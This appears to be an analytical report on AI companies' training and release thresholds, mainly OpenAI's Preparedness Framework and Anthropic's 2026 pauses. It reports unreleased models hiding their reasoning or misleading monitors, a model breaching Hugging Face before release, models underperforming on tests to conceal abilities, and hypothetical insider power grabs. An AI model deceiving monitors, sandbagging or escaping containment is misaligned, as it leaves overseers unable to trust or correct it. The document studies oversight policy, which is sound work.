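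Any company can use the same reasoning about all the others. If each expects the rest to go ahead regardless, none will stop, and each will seem to have been right. Events in 2026 fit this only partly. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August, days after Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. By November, Anthropic was delaying pretraining too. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Companies can evidently slow down for some weeks without their rivals' agreement, but no company has tried doing so for a full year.

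The argument from competition favours a higher threshold for training than for release, because a company that trains a model without releasing it gives up sales but keeps its technical lead. However, it doesn't determine how high the training threshold should be. A careless rival is a reason to continue at the release threshold, at the development threshold and at any level above it, and companies fear that rival more as the technology becomes more dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause. The argument also justifies releasing dangerous models, since sales pay for the next training run.

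The argument also assumes that rivals will carry on if one developer stops, which would not be true under a common limit that worked. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), he agrees that "a unilateral temporary pause" would not be enough and concludes that governments should stop the creation of such systems altogether. Amodei's proposals are milder but would also bind his rivals. They would allow the authorities to block training and internal use, as well as release, when a model poses unacceptable risks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).

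### Models kept inside the company

The four arguments mostly treat the time between training and release as temporary. But in November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described a debate at the leading companies about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some insiders went further and thought the companies should stop training new models.

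According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it. One researcher expected that models smarter than their makers could trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

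An internal-only policy is a poor answer to that problem because the reported failures happened inside the companies, during tests by their own staff, although it would keep the models away from criminals. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

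Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise under discussion, in which businesses, scientists and mathematicians would get access to narrower products without the model's full abilities. This would share some of the benefits and make misuse harder, but the full model would still exist and the company would still be using it.

### What outsiders cannot see

Once a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of this information. Regulators then need information to know what to investigate, but only an investigation could force the company to provide it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit their trial protocols before testing.

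The gap between what a company has and what the public knows about can last a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The study predicts that such gaps will grow, for two reasons. A model that can do the work of scarce and expensive AI researchers may be worth more to its developer than to customers, and a company that hides its best model prevents competitors from using it or learning from it.

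By August 2026 Anthropic was in a position close to the one described above. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), its staff used an unreleased "Model 2" "heavily" for coding, other multi-step work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report. Having two thresholds therefore doesn't have to lead to secrecy, and a framework could require a company to disclose any model that it keeps between them.

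*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a disclosure might contain. A company would report how its internal models differ from its public ones, what share of its computing power the internal models use, which tasks they do and how long they work without human direction. It would also report who has access to them, which uses it forbids and whether it has tried to make the models fool its monitors. It would update test scores at every major internal release or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

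Outside reviewers can find faults in a developer's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure has risks. Competitors could learn about a company's research strategy, and might speed up their own work if they saw the company moving computing power to internal use. A misaligned model could use a published description of its monitors to evade them. They therefore propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders. They admit that this can't remove the risk that regulators will find a company's practices concerning, but disclosure is meant to let regulators identify such practices.

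After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fact that lawmakers had to ask suggests they were learning little through existing channels.

### Power from private access

Keeping a dangerous model from the public also gives people inside the company an ability that nobody else has. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists avoiding such a concentration of power among the most prominent arguments for giving people access to AI systems. Companies with the data and computing power to build the best models already have unusual influence over the field's direction.

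Cybersecurity is a modest real example. When AI companies began offering their strongest hacking models only to selected customers, they gained a say in which defenders could use the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in the industry. A bank or hospital without access is at a disadvantage if its attackers have it.

Stix and colleagues worry about a much worse outcome, in which insiders use AI to seize political power. In one of their scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a company's next model. Ordinary corporate abuse needs accomplices and leaves a paper trail, but this group could have AI systems do the accomplices' work. The group might be able to take power if the model were good enough at persuasion, strategy and hacking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*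 (2025) likewise considers an extreme in which almost all power ends up with one country, one company or even one person. These cases are hypothetical and would require models far more capable than those needed to unsettle the cybersecurity market. Still, the danger in them grows as the gap widens between the AI that insiders can use and the AI available to everyone else.

A company could narrow the gap between its private and released models by releasing more powerful ones, but this would also give criminals the dangerous ability. It could instead lower its development threshold, so that it never builds the powerful private model. This would sacrifice more research and revenue, but it would reduce both misuse and the concentration of power. People who object to private access because it concentrates power therefore have a reason to want the two thresholds close together, and those who also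 fear misuse should want both low.

Giving governments the power to stop training would transfer some control to them but might not make that control more accountable. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

### The pressure to release

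A company that trains a model above its release threshold gives up more money by withholding it than it would have by not training it. Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and the company expects the model to earn $3 billion. If it cancels the run beforehand, it gives up a profit of $1 billion. Once it has spent the $2 billion, withholding the model means giving up the full $3 billion. The model is just as dangerous, but the company now has three times as much to gain from deciding that its safeguards are good enough.

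Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should police themselves given their commercial incentives. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

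Some of the evidence is ambiguous. In early September, Anthropic announced that its new models would interrupt users' medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described this as a commercially friendly message. It may have been, but better filters would also produce fewer false alarms, and the percentages don't show how many dangerous requests got through.

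Anthropic later acted against its immediate commercial interest. The Straits Times reported that by the end of November, weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on the market and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Those two problems make each other worse, because a company under pressure will more readily accept an uncertain test result that permits a release.

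This objection is a reason to make the difficult decision before the expensive run begins. A company can do that by setting a lower development threshold. If it keeps the higher one, it can at least publish its conditions for release in advance and let someone without a financial interest decide whether the model meets them.

### Models that help build their successors

The remaining objection is that a company can use a model for AI research as soon as training ends, before any customer uses it. The model can help produce a more capable one, which then replaces it. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with today's private model determines what it can release later.

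Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms improve about threefold each year, meaning that after a year developers need only a third of the computing power to reach the same performance. If AI systems doing research raised this to ninefold, a company would make a year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. Outsiders may see no sign of this speedup, because better software requires no new data centres.

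This was hypothetical in April 2025. In November 2026, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up with the full acceleration they would allow.

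The release threshold doesn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research. If the development threshold is much higher, the company can do this with models far more capable than any it could release, while telling itself that they are safely contained. The argument from competition justifies this use, but the arguments from misuse and safety research don't. And when one company speeds up its research this way, its rivals have a reason to do the same.

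Anthropic has begun to restrict this use separately. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost absurdly inadequate, and compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down slightly. Over six generations of models, Häggström's illustrative number, the 14-day waits would add up to only twelve weeks, and even 90-day waits would add up to about a year and a half.

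## How the levels are defined and justified

A release threshold protects people only if models reach it before they become dangerous to the public, and a development threshold only if models reach it before training becomes dangerous. OpenAI has defined its levels three times, in December 2023, April 2025 and May 2026. It has given reasonable grounds for the lower threshold, which governs release, but much weaker grounds for the higher one, which governs development.

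### The parts of a threshold

Under the 2025 framework, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI built this definition from five parts:

1. A *threat model* describes how the capability leads to harm. Here, terrorists who don't work for any government use the model to make a known kind of weapon, so attacks become more frequent.
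2. The *actor* is the person who gets the help. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background in a relevant subject. Experts need less help to make the same weapon, so a threshold for experts would be lower.
3. The *baseline* is what the actor could do without the model. OpenAI assumes unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
4. The *severity bar* sets how much harm the threat must be able to cause. OpenAI's bar is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
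5. The *line* is the amount of help that counts. OpenAI requires "meaningful" help that enables the novice to succeed, but gives no number, such as how many more novices in a hundred would have to succeed.

The year in the baseline matters because AI tools keep improving. If OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was already available, including its own previous model, ten models in a row could each add a little risk without any of them reaching the threshold. The 2023 definitions had this weakness because OpenAI compared models with "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, without giving a date.

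OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective keeps it from being the least careful company, but every company could make the same promise and still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

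### Which capabilities get a threshold

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for capabilities that create a risk meeting five criteria, which it adapted partly from Meta's framework:

- *Plausible*: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm would exceed the severity bar.
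- *Net new*: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using 2021 tools and no frontier AI.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

A danger can fail the measurability test because it is hard to study, even if it is large. OpenAI left nuclear weapons off the list in 2025 partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which are a better reason to worry less. A threshold that nobody can test for would have limited use, but a company could still restrict a model as a precaution when it can't measure the danger.

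The last criterion excludes harm that builds up slowly and society can correct. This may explain the removal of persuasion better than OpenAI's own reference to severe harm, since propaganda usually takes time to work and opponents can answer it. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria at all, but find that neither company explains why the excluded categories don't meet them.

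AI self-improvement is unusual on the list because a model that is good at AI research doesn't directly hurt anyone. OpenAI includes it because faster research could produce other dangerous capabilities before the company noticed or prepared for them. The severe harm would come from those later capabilities, so the case for this threshold depends on a longer and less certain chain of causes than the case for the weapons and hacking thresholds.

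### The four levels of 2023

The table puts the 2023 definitions in general terms.

| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | helps attackers only with tasks such as translation and data analysis | makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example more than twice as fast at key tasks | without human help, shows how to exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | without human help, develops working exploits for unknown flaws in all software, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
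| CBRN | about as useful as textbooks and search engines | helps existing experts create a known threat | helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with introductory training create a threat | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole production process with connected equipment and no human help |
| Persuasion | as persuasive as a low-quality article | as persuasive as typical human writing or conversation | as persuasive as someone who can change a whole country | can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests |
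| Model autonomy | takes single steps when told to | completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | does open-ended AI research tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | survives and copies itself in the wild, steals its own weights despite current security, or does AI research entirely by itself |

OpenAI published a rationale for each of these definitions. Many of the rationales rest on the idea that a model becomes dangerous when it replaces something scarce for attackers. Many people can translate an email, so a model that only translates for hackers is rated low. Carrying out an attack takes skill that people generally learn from experience, so a model that speeds up this work is rated medium. Ways to break into well-defended systems are rare and valuable, and hackers at many skill levels could use them, so a model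 that supplies them is rated high.

The same logic applies to persuasion. A polished podcast or a long one-to-one conversation takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce anything up to its own level at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore defined each level by the human work that a model at that level would make nearly free.

This reasoning explains the order of the levels better than their exact positions. It gives a good reason to worry more about a model that speeds up skilled hackers than about one that translates for them, but no reason to draw the line at twice the speed instead of three times. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the framework existed but thought the "critical" thresholds were too high, since getting one wrong could mean losing everything. He also thought the "high" threshold for autonomy was too high.

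### High and Critical since 2025

The two levels kept in 2025 are High, which covers capabilities that make existing threats worse, and Critical, which covers capabilities that could create a threat with "no ready precedent".

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | helps novices create known threats | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process for a regulated or new biological threat with connected equipment and no human help |
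| Cybersecurity | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | without human help, develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
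| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months |

In biology, a High model could cause more attacks of kinds that doctors and police have at least planned for, while a Critical model could help create a disease with no vaccine. A company may also get more warning of the danger from a High model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman expects small-scale misuse of a model in biology or hacking to come before large-scale misuse. If the company offers the model only through an API, it can withdraw it once the small-scale misuse appears. A new pathogen might kill millions the first time somebody used it, so the company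 could not count on learning from smaller attacks.

The distinction between High and Critical is based on the kind of harm, not its probability. A High model that makes known attacks much more common could therefore cause more deaths on average than a Critical model that makes an unprecedented attack barely possible. Some of the 2025 definitions also moved a threshold without any published estimate of how much this would raise or lower risk.

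#### Cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's 2023 definition, a model could reach the critical level by developing exploits for unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". Taken literally, this meant that a model would stay below this part of the threshold if there was a single program it couldn't exploit. In 2025 OpenAI changed the phrase to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This lowered the threshold, because a model that can break all software can also break many hardened systems, but the reverse isn't true.

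The new wording mattered in 2026, when OpenAI explained its Critical designation for Astra by writing that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That closely matches the 2025 definition. The capability OpenAI described wouldn't have met the 2023 framework's "all software" test, although Astra might still have been Critical under that framework if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

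OpenAI has not published a number for "many". Someone also has to decide which systems are hardened and critical, so test results alone can't determine whether a model meets the definition. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

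Stein-Perlman criticised both thresholds in 2025. He called the Critical threshold "extremely high" even after the change. He found the High threshold vague and worried that its emphasis on "automating" would miss a model that made human hackers far more effective without replacing them. The old medium level had covered such models but had not restricted their release.

#### Biology and chemistry

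OpenAI raised the Critical threshold for biological and chemical threats by narrowing its definition in two ways. A model no longer counts as Critical for helping anyone at all create a known threat, and fully automated production now counts only for biological threats. A model that could coach an untrained person through making a known weapon would therefore have been Critical in 2023 but would now be only High.

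Dropping the coaching case fits the new distinction, because a known weapon is an existing threat no matter how many people can make it. In 2023, however, OpenAI argued that letting anyone create such weapons "would maximally extend accessibility". The number of people who can carry out an attack surely affects how many attacks happen, but under the new definition no increase in that number can make a model Critical.

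OpenAI also removed the part of the old High definition that covered models that help an expert develop a weak new threat. In 2023 it treated such a model as an early sign that catastrophic new threats were coming. Under the 2025 wording, the model is not Critical because the threat isn't highly dangerous, and it is not High unless it can also help novices with known threats. OpenAI has therefore lost an early warning for the Critical threshold, which is the one it most needs to anticipate.

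#### AI research

OpenAI's 2023 example of a critical AI researcher was a model that finds and confirms, entirely by itself, a way to double *compute efficiency*, which means getting the same performance from half the computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Apollo Research took as its starting point, the whole field takes about seven and a half months to make that much progress:

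$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 3} \approx 0.63 \text{ years}.$$

A model could in principle do this only once, but the 2025 speed test requires it to sustain a faster pace for several months. The model has to cause a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. The threshold is higher in that a single breakthrough is no longer enough, but lower in that the model doesn't have to work without people.

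The speed test has a serious flaw as a limit on development, because OpenAI could confirm that the pace was sustained only after building the models that the threshold should have made it reconsider building. At one generation every four weeks, it would produce about three generations in three months. OpenAI recognises that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The leading indicator could give warning early enough, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" or describe a test for it. METR found a nearly twofold speed-up at Anthropic in November 2026, well short of fivefold.

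The old autonomy category also had a critical case for a model that could steal its own weights under the company's current security. This case suited a development threshold especially well because it directly concerned whether the company could keep control of a model before release. The threshold would rise as the company improved its security. No Critical threshold has covered this ability since 2025.

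### The severity bar and the three tiers

In 2023, OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or of "many individuals" being killed or severely harmed. In 2025, it replaced "many" with "thousands". OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work cover smaller harms.

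In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars in the 2025 bar mean at least 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the new bar is at least 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

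The governance document has three tiers for each of three kinds of risk:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | as useful as public resources, or gives technical help with known methods of attack | removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks for small organisations | develops exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
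| CBRN | gives minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or automates the whole production of a biological one |
| Loss of control | completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many forms of detection | surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing |

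For hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat OpenAI's 2025 definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Tier 1 combines abilities that OpenAI would have rated low or medium in 2023. So OpenAI lowered its severity threshold at least fortyfold without changing the capability thresholds.

The lines may still be right, since the same hacking ability could cause a $1 billion loss in one attack and a $200 billion loss in another. But if OpenAI had calculated the lines from the bar, such a large change should have moved at least some of them. For instance, a model that gives minor help to experts might contribute to an attack that kills 60 people but not to one that kills thousands. The bar seems to determine which subjects OpenAI worries about, but not how capable a model must be before the company acts.

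The tiers for loss of control cover some of the dangers that the 2025 framework left to further research. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Tier 3 will be difficult to recognise, because it includes models that can evade monitors without being reliably detected. Testers can ask a model to evade a monitor and see how often it succeeds, but a model might do badly on purpose to hide its abilities. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation as a fourth kind of risk but sets no tiers for it, because it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

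### Starting from a tolerable level of risk

A company could instead start with a risk threshold and derive its capability thresholds from it, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. This would take three steps:

1. The company would choose a type of harm and the highest acceptable probability of it.
2. It would build a *risk model*, which traces the paths from a capability to the harm, including how many people would want to misuse the model and what might stop them.
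3. It would find the capability at which the risk exceeds the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back below. That capability becomes the threshold.

American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to decide what to require of power plants in general. Many industries also use two limits on a single scale of risk. Above the upper limit, an activity is unacceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Britain introduced this principle in a 1974 workplace safety law, and critics have said that it is vague and stifles innovation.

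These limits resemble the two AI thresholds, but unlike the thresholds, both limits measure the same thing. In the British nuclear industry, the upper limit is 100 times the lower one. Nobody can state such a ratio for High and Critical.

#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company has two models and will accept no more than five additional deaths a year on average from each. Model H can help novices make a known biological weapon, and Model C can help experts design a new one. Every number below is invented. A model's added expected deaths per year are the yearly chance of an attack that it adds, multiplied by the number of people the attack would kill.

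| | Model H | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one attack | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Added yearly chance of an attack, without safeguards | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Added expected deaths a year, without safeguards | 20 | 20 |
| Share of attacks that safeguards prevent | 95% | 95% |
| Added yearly chance, with safeguards | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Added expected deaths a year, with safeguards | 1 | 1 |

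The company can't release either model without safeguards, but it can release both with them. To turn this limit into capability thresholds for Model H, let *T* be the tolerated number of deaths a year, *D* the deaths in one attack and *s* the share of attacks that get past the safeguards. The highest tolerable chance of attack, measured on the model without safeguards, is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{T}{D \times s}.$$

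With no safeguards, *s* is 1 and the limit is 5 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 400. A model above this level needs safeguards before release. If the release safeguards let 5% of attacks through, the limit rises to 1 in 20, and above that level those safeguards are not enough. If the company's internal protections let only 0.5% through, it could train a model with a raw risk of up to 1 in 2.

In this example, the development threshold is ten times as high as the release threshold because the internal protections let through a tenth as many attacks. This gives a company a principled way to set the gap between the two, if it can estimate how much better its protections work before release than after. For a danger that internal protections stop no better than public ones, such as a model acting on its own, the two thresholds would be equal.

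The calculation treats Models H and C as equally dangerous, which many people would reject. Some regulators avoid this result by setting a separate limit for each size of disaster. Suppose the limit were 1 in 1,000 a year for attacks that kill at least a thousand people, and 1 in 10 million for attacks that kill at least a million. With safeguards, Model H would pass at 1 in 2,000, but Model C would fail at 1 in 2 million, which is five times its limit. A rule like this could justify OpenAI's stricter treatment of Critical models, but OpenAI has not published one.

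#### Why companies don't do this yet

Small changes in the estimates would reverse the decision. If the true added chance for Model H were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the expected deaths with safeguards would be between 0.1 and 10 a year, a range that includes the limit. If the company wanted to release the model, it could also get below the limit by assuming that its safeguards stop more than 75% of attacks.

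Still, Koessler and colleagues see advantages in stating a limit. A company that has named an acceptable risk in advance can't easily raise it after seeing the results. It can also measure the risks from hacking and biology in the same unit, so that it doesn't spend heavily on reducing one while tolerating ten times as much of the other. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the limit, because the choice involves weighing deaths against benefits and costs on everyone's behalf.

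They also suggest that ignoring probability can make capability thresholds too strict. Companies mostly consider whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, although attackers might never get access to the model or society might strengthen its defences first. Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman, however, think some of OpenAI's thresholds are too lax. Without probability estimates, it is hard to tell whether a particular threshold is too strict or too lax.

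Later work by the organisation SaferAI turns the idea into a pair of measurements. As Stelling and colleagues explain it, a company first states its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm. It then chooses one indicator for the danger, such as a test score, and another for the safeguards, such as the share of attacks they stop. If the first indicator reaches a set level, the second must reach its own set level, and a risk model must show that this keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. If the company can't meet the second level, it should pause.

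When the team scored twelve companies' frameworks against criteria drawn from this approach, every company got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and none published probability or severity scores for its risks. OpenAI had the highest score for risk analysis and evaluation, at 28%. The team judged only the published frameworks, so a company might have better estimates that it keeps private. In a 2026 document, OpenAI wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from hacking, CBRN threats and loss of control, but the document doesn't include the estimates or a number for the risk the company will accept.

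### Why the higher line sits where it does

The High threshold for biology is tied most closely to evidence, because researchers can compare how people perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. They still have to judge how large a difference is "meaningful". The other High thresholds are harder to test this way, but each describes something that people already do and that a model might make cheaper or more common.

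Critical thresholds can't draw on the same kind of experience, since OpenAI defines them by their lack of precedent. There is no record of how often experts use AI to create new pathogens, or of what happens to a company whose research suddenly runs five times as fast. OpenAI therefore has to rely mostly on judgment, whereas other industries can count accidents and near misses when they set limits. Words such as "many" and "highly dangerous" postpone much of that judgment until a model is already being tested.

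OpenAI's reasons for restricting development at the Critical level also differ by category. In AI research, it fears that progress could become too fast for it to oversee its own models. In cybersecurity, it fears that somebody could use the model to attack targets including OpenAI's own infrastructure. Both dangers can arise before release. In biology, it fears that a new pathogen could kill millions of people, and says that society has few defences. This is a strong reason to keep the model from the public, but a reason to stop training only if the company doubts that it can keep the model secure.

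In cybersecurity, OpenAI's explanation of the High level weakens the case for waiting until Critical. In 2025, OpenAI warned that a High model that could also work for long periods without direction might bypass its sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine the company's control of every other risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the unreleased model that breached Hugging Face was not Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical. So a model that OpenAI had not placed at its highest level did harm outside the company before release. This shows that a model doesn't need an unprecedented ability to be dangerous during development, although a single breach may reflect a weak sandbox more than a badly placed threshold.

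OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, and its later proposals rely less on the novelty of a threat. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI conceded that matching the rigour of those industries would be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unprecedented complexity.

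People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal that builds on Pachocki's call for a shared limit. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, and OpenAI wants the first to prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Losing that ability is a clearer reason to stop training than the novelty of a threat, because a company that can't monitor a model can't know whether its other safeguards are working. The thresholds could rise as methods of control improved.

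## How a model is assigned a level and cleared for release

OpenAI's definitions leave room for judgment, much of which falls to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that advises the chief executive on each model's level and safeguards. The group starts from test scores, but they don't determine the level on their own. In both biology and hacking, OpenAI first treated a model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

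### From test scores to a decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model goes through the procedure if it could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't already cover. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also includes some agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, and older models whose conditions change, for instance because OpenAI wants to publish the weights. The procedure has eight steps:

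1. OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The biology tests, for instance, cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon.
2. Staff put the scores in a *capabilities report*, with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
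3. The group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that the evidence is too thin to tell.
4. If the group wants more evidence, it can order a *deep dive*. Experts may try to get dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators may test it, or researchers may run a laboratory study.
5. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a *safeguards report*. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match safeguards to each, and estimate how much risk remains.
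6. The group recommends release, asks for more tests of the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
7. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
8. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

The group is supposed to weigh all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is, so it could place a model below High despite a high test score. This discretion is sensible when the tests are crude, but it also means an outsider can't work out a model's level from its scores.

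The group can't block a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says does not have the ability to "filibuster". Only the board can overrule the chief executive, and the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand. The group's influence comes mostly from the record OpenAI keeps of the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary.

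In its 2026 governance document, OpenAI added that it records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This could be one of the more useful parts of the procedure. For example, if the justification depends on nobody finding a reliable jailbreak, the record makes clear that the company should reassess the risk when somebody finds one.

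### Why a test score is a lower bound

Testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model can't rule out that somebody else will succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more time. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI tries to raise this lower bound on a model's capabilities by testing the model at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses, and with the best available *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Refusals can still distort the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a document on the model's tests and safeguards, reports that an earlier model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions on one biology test, which made it look less capable than it was. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed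 a threshold, it counts such responses as correct.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each try. If the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in 12 is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{12} \approx 93\%.$$

The same model could therefore score 20% or 93%. OpenAI used both kinds of score for GPT-5.3-Codex. It measured success over 12 attempts on hacking competitions, which fits cases where an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. It measured success on a single attempt in a test of consistency, because an attacker who fails repeatedly is more likely to be caught.

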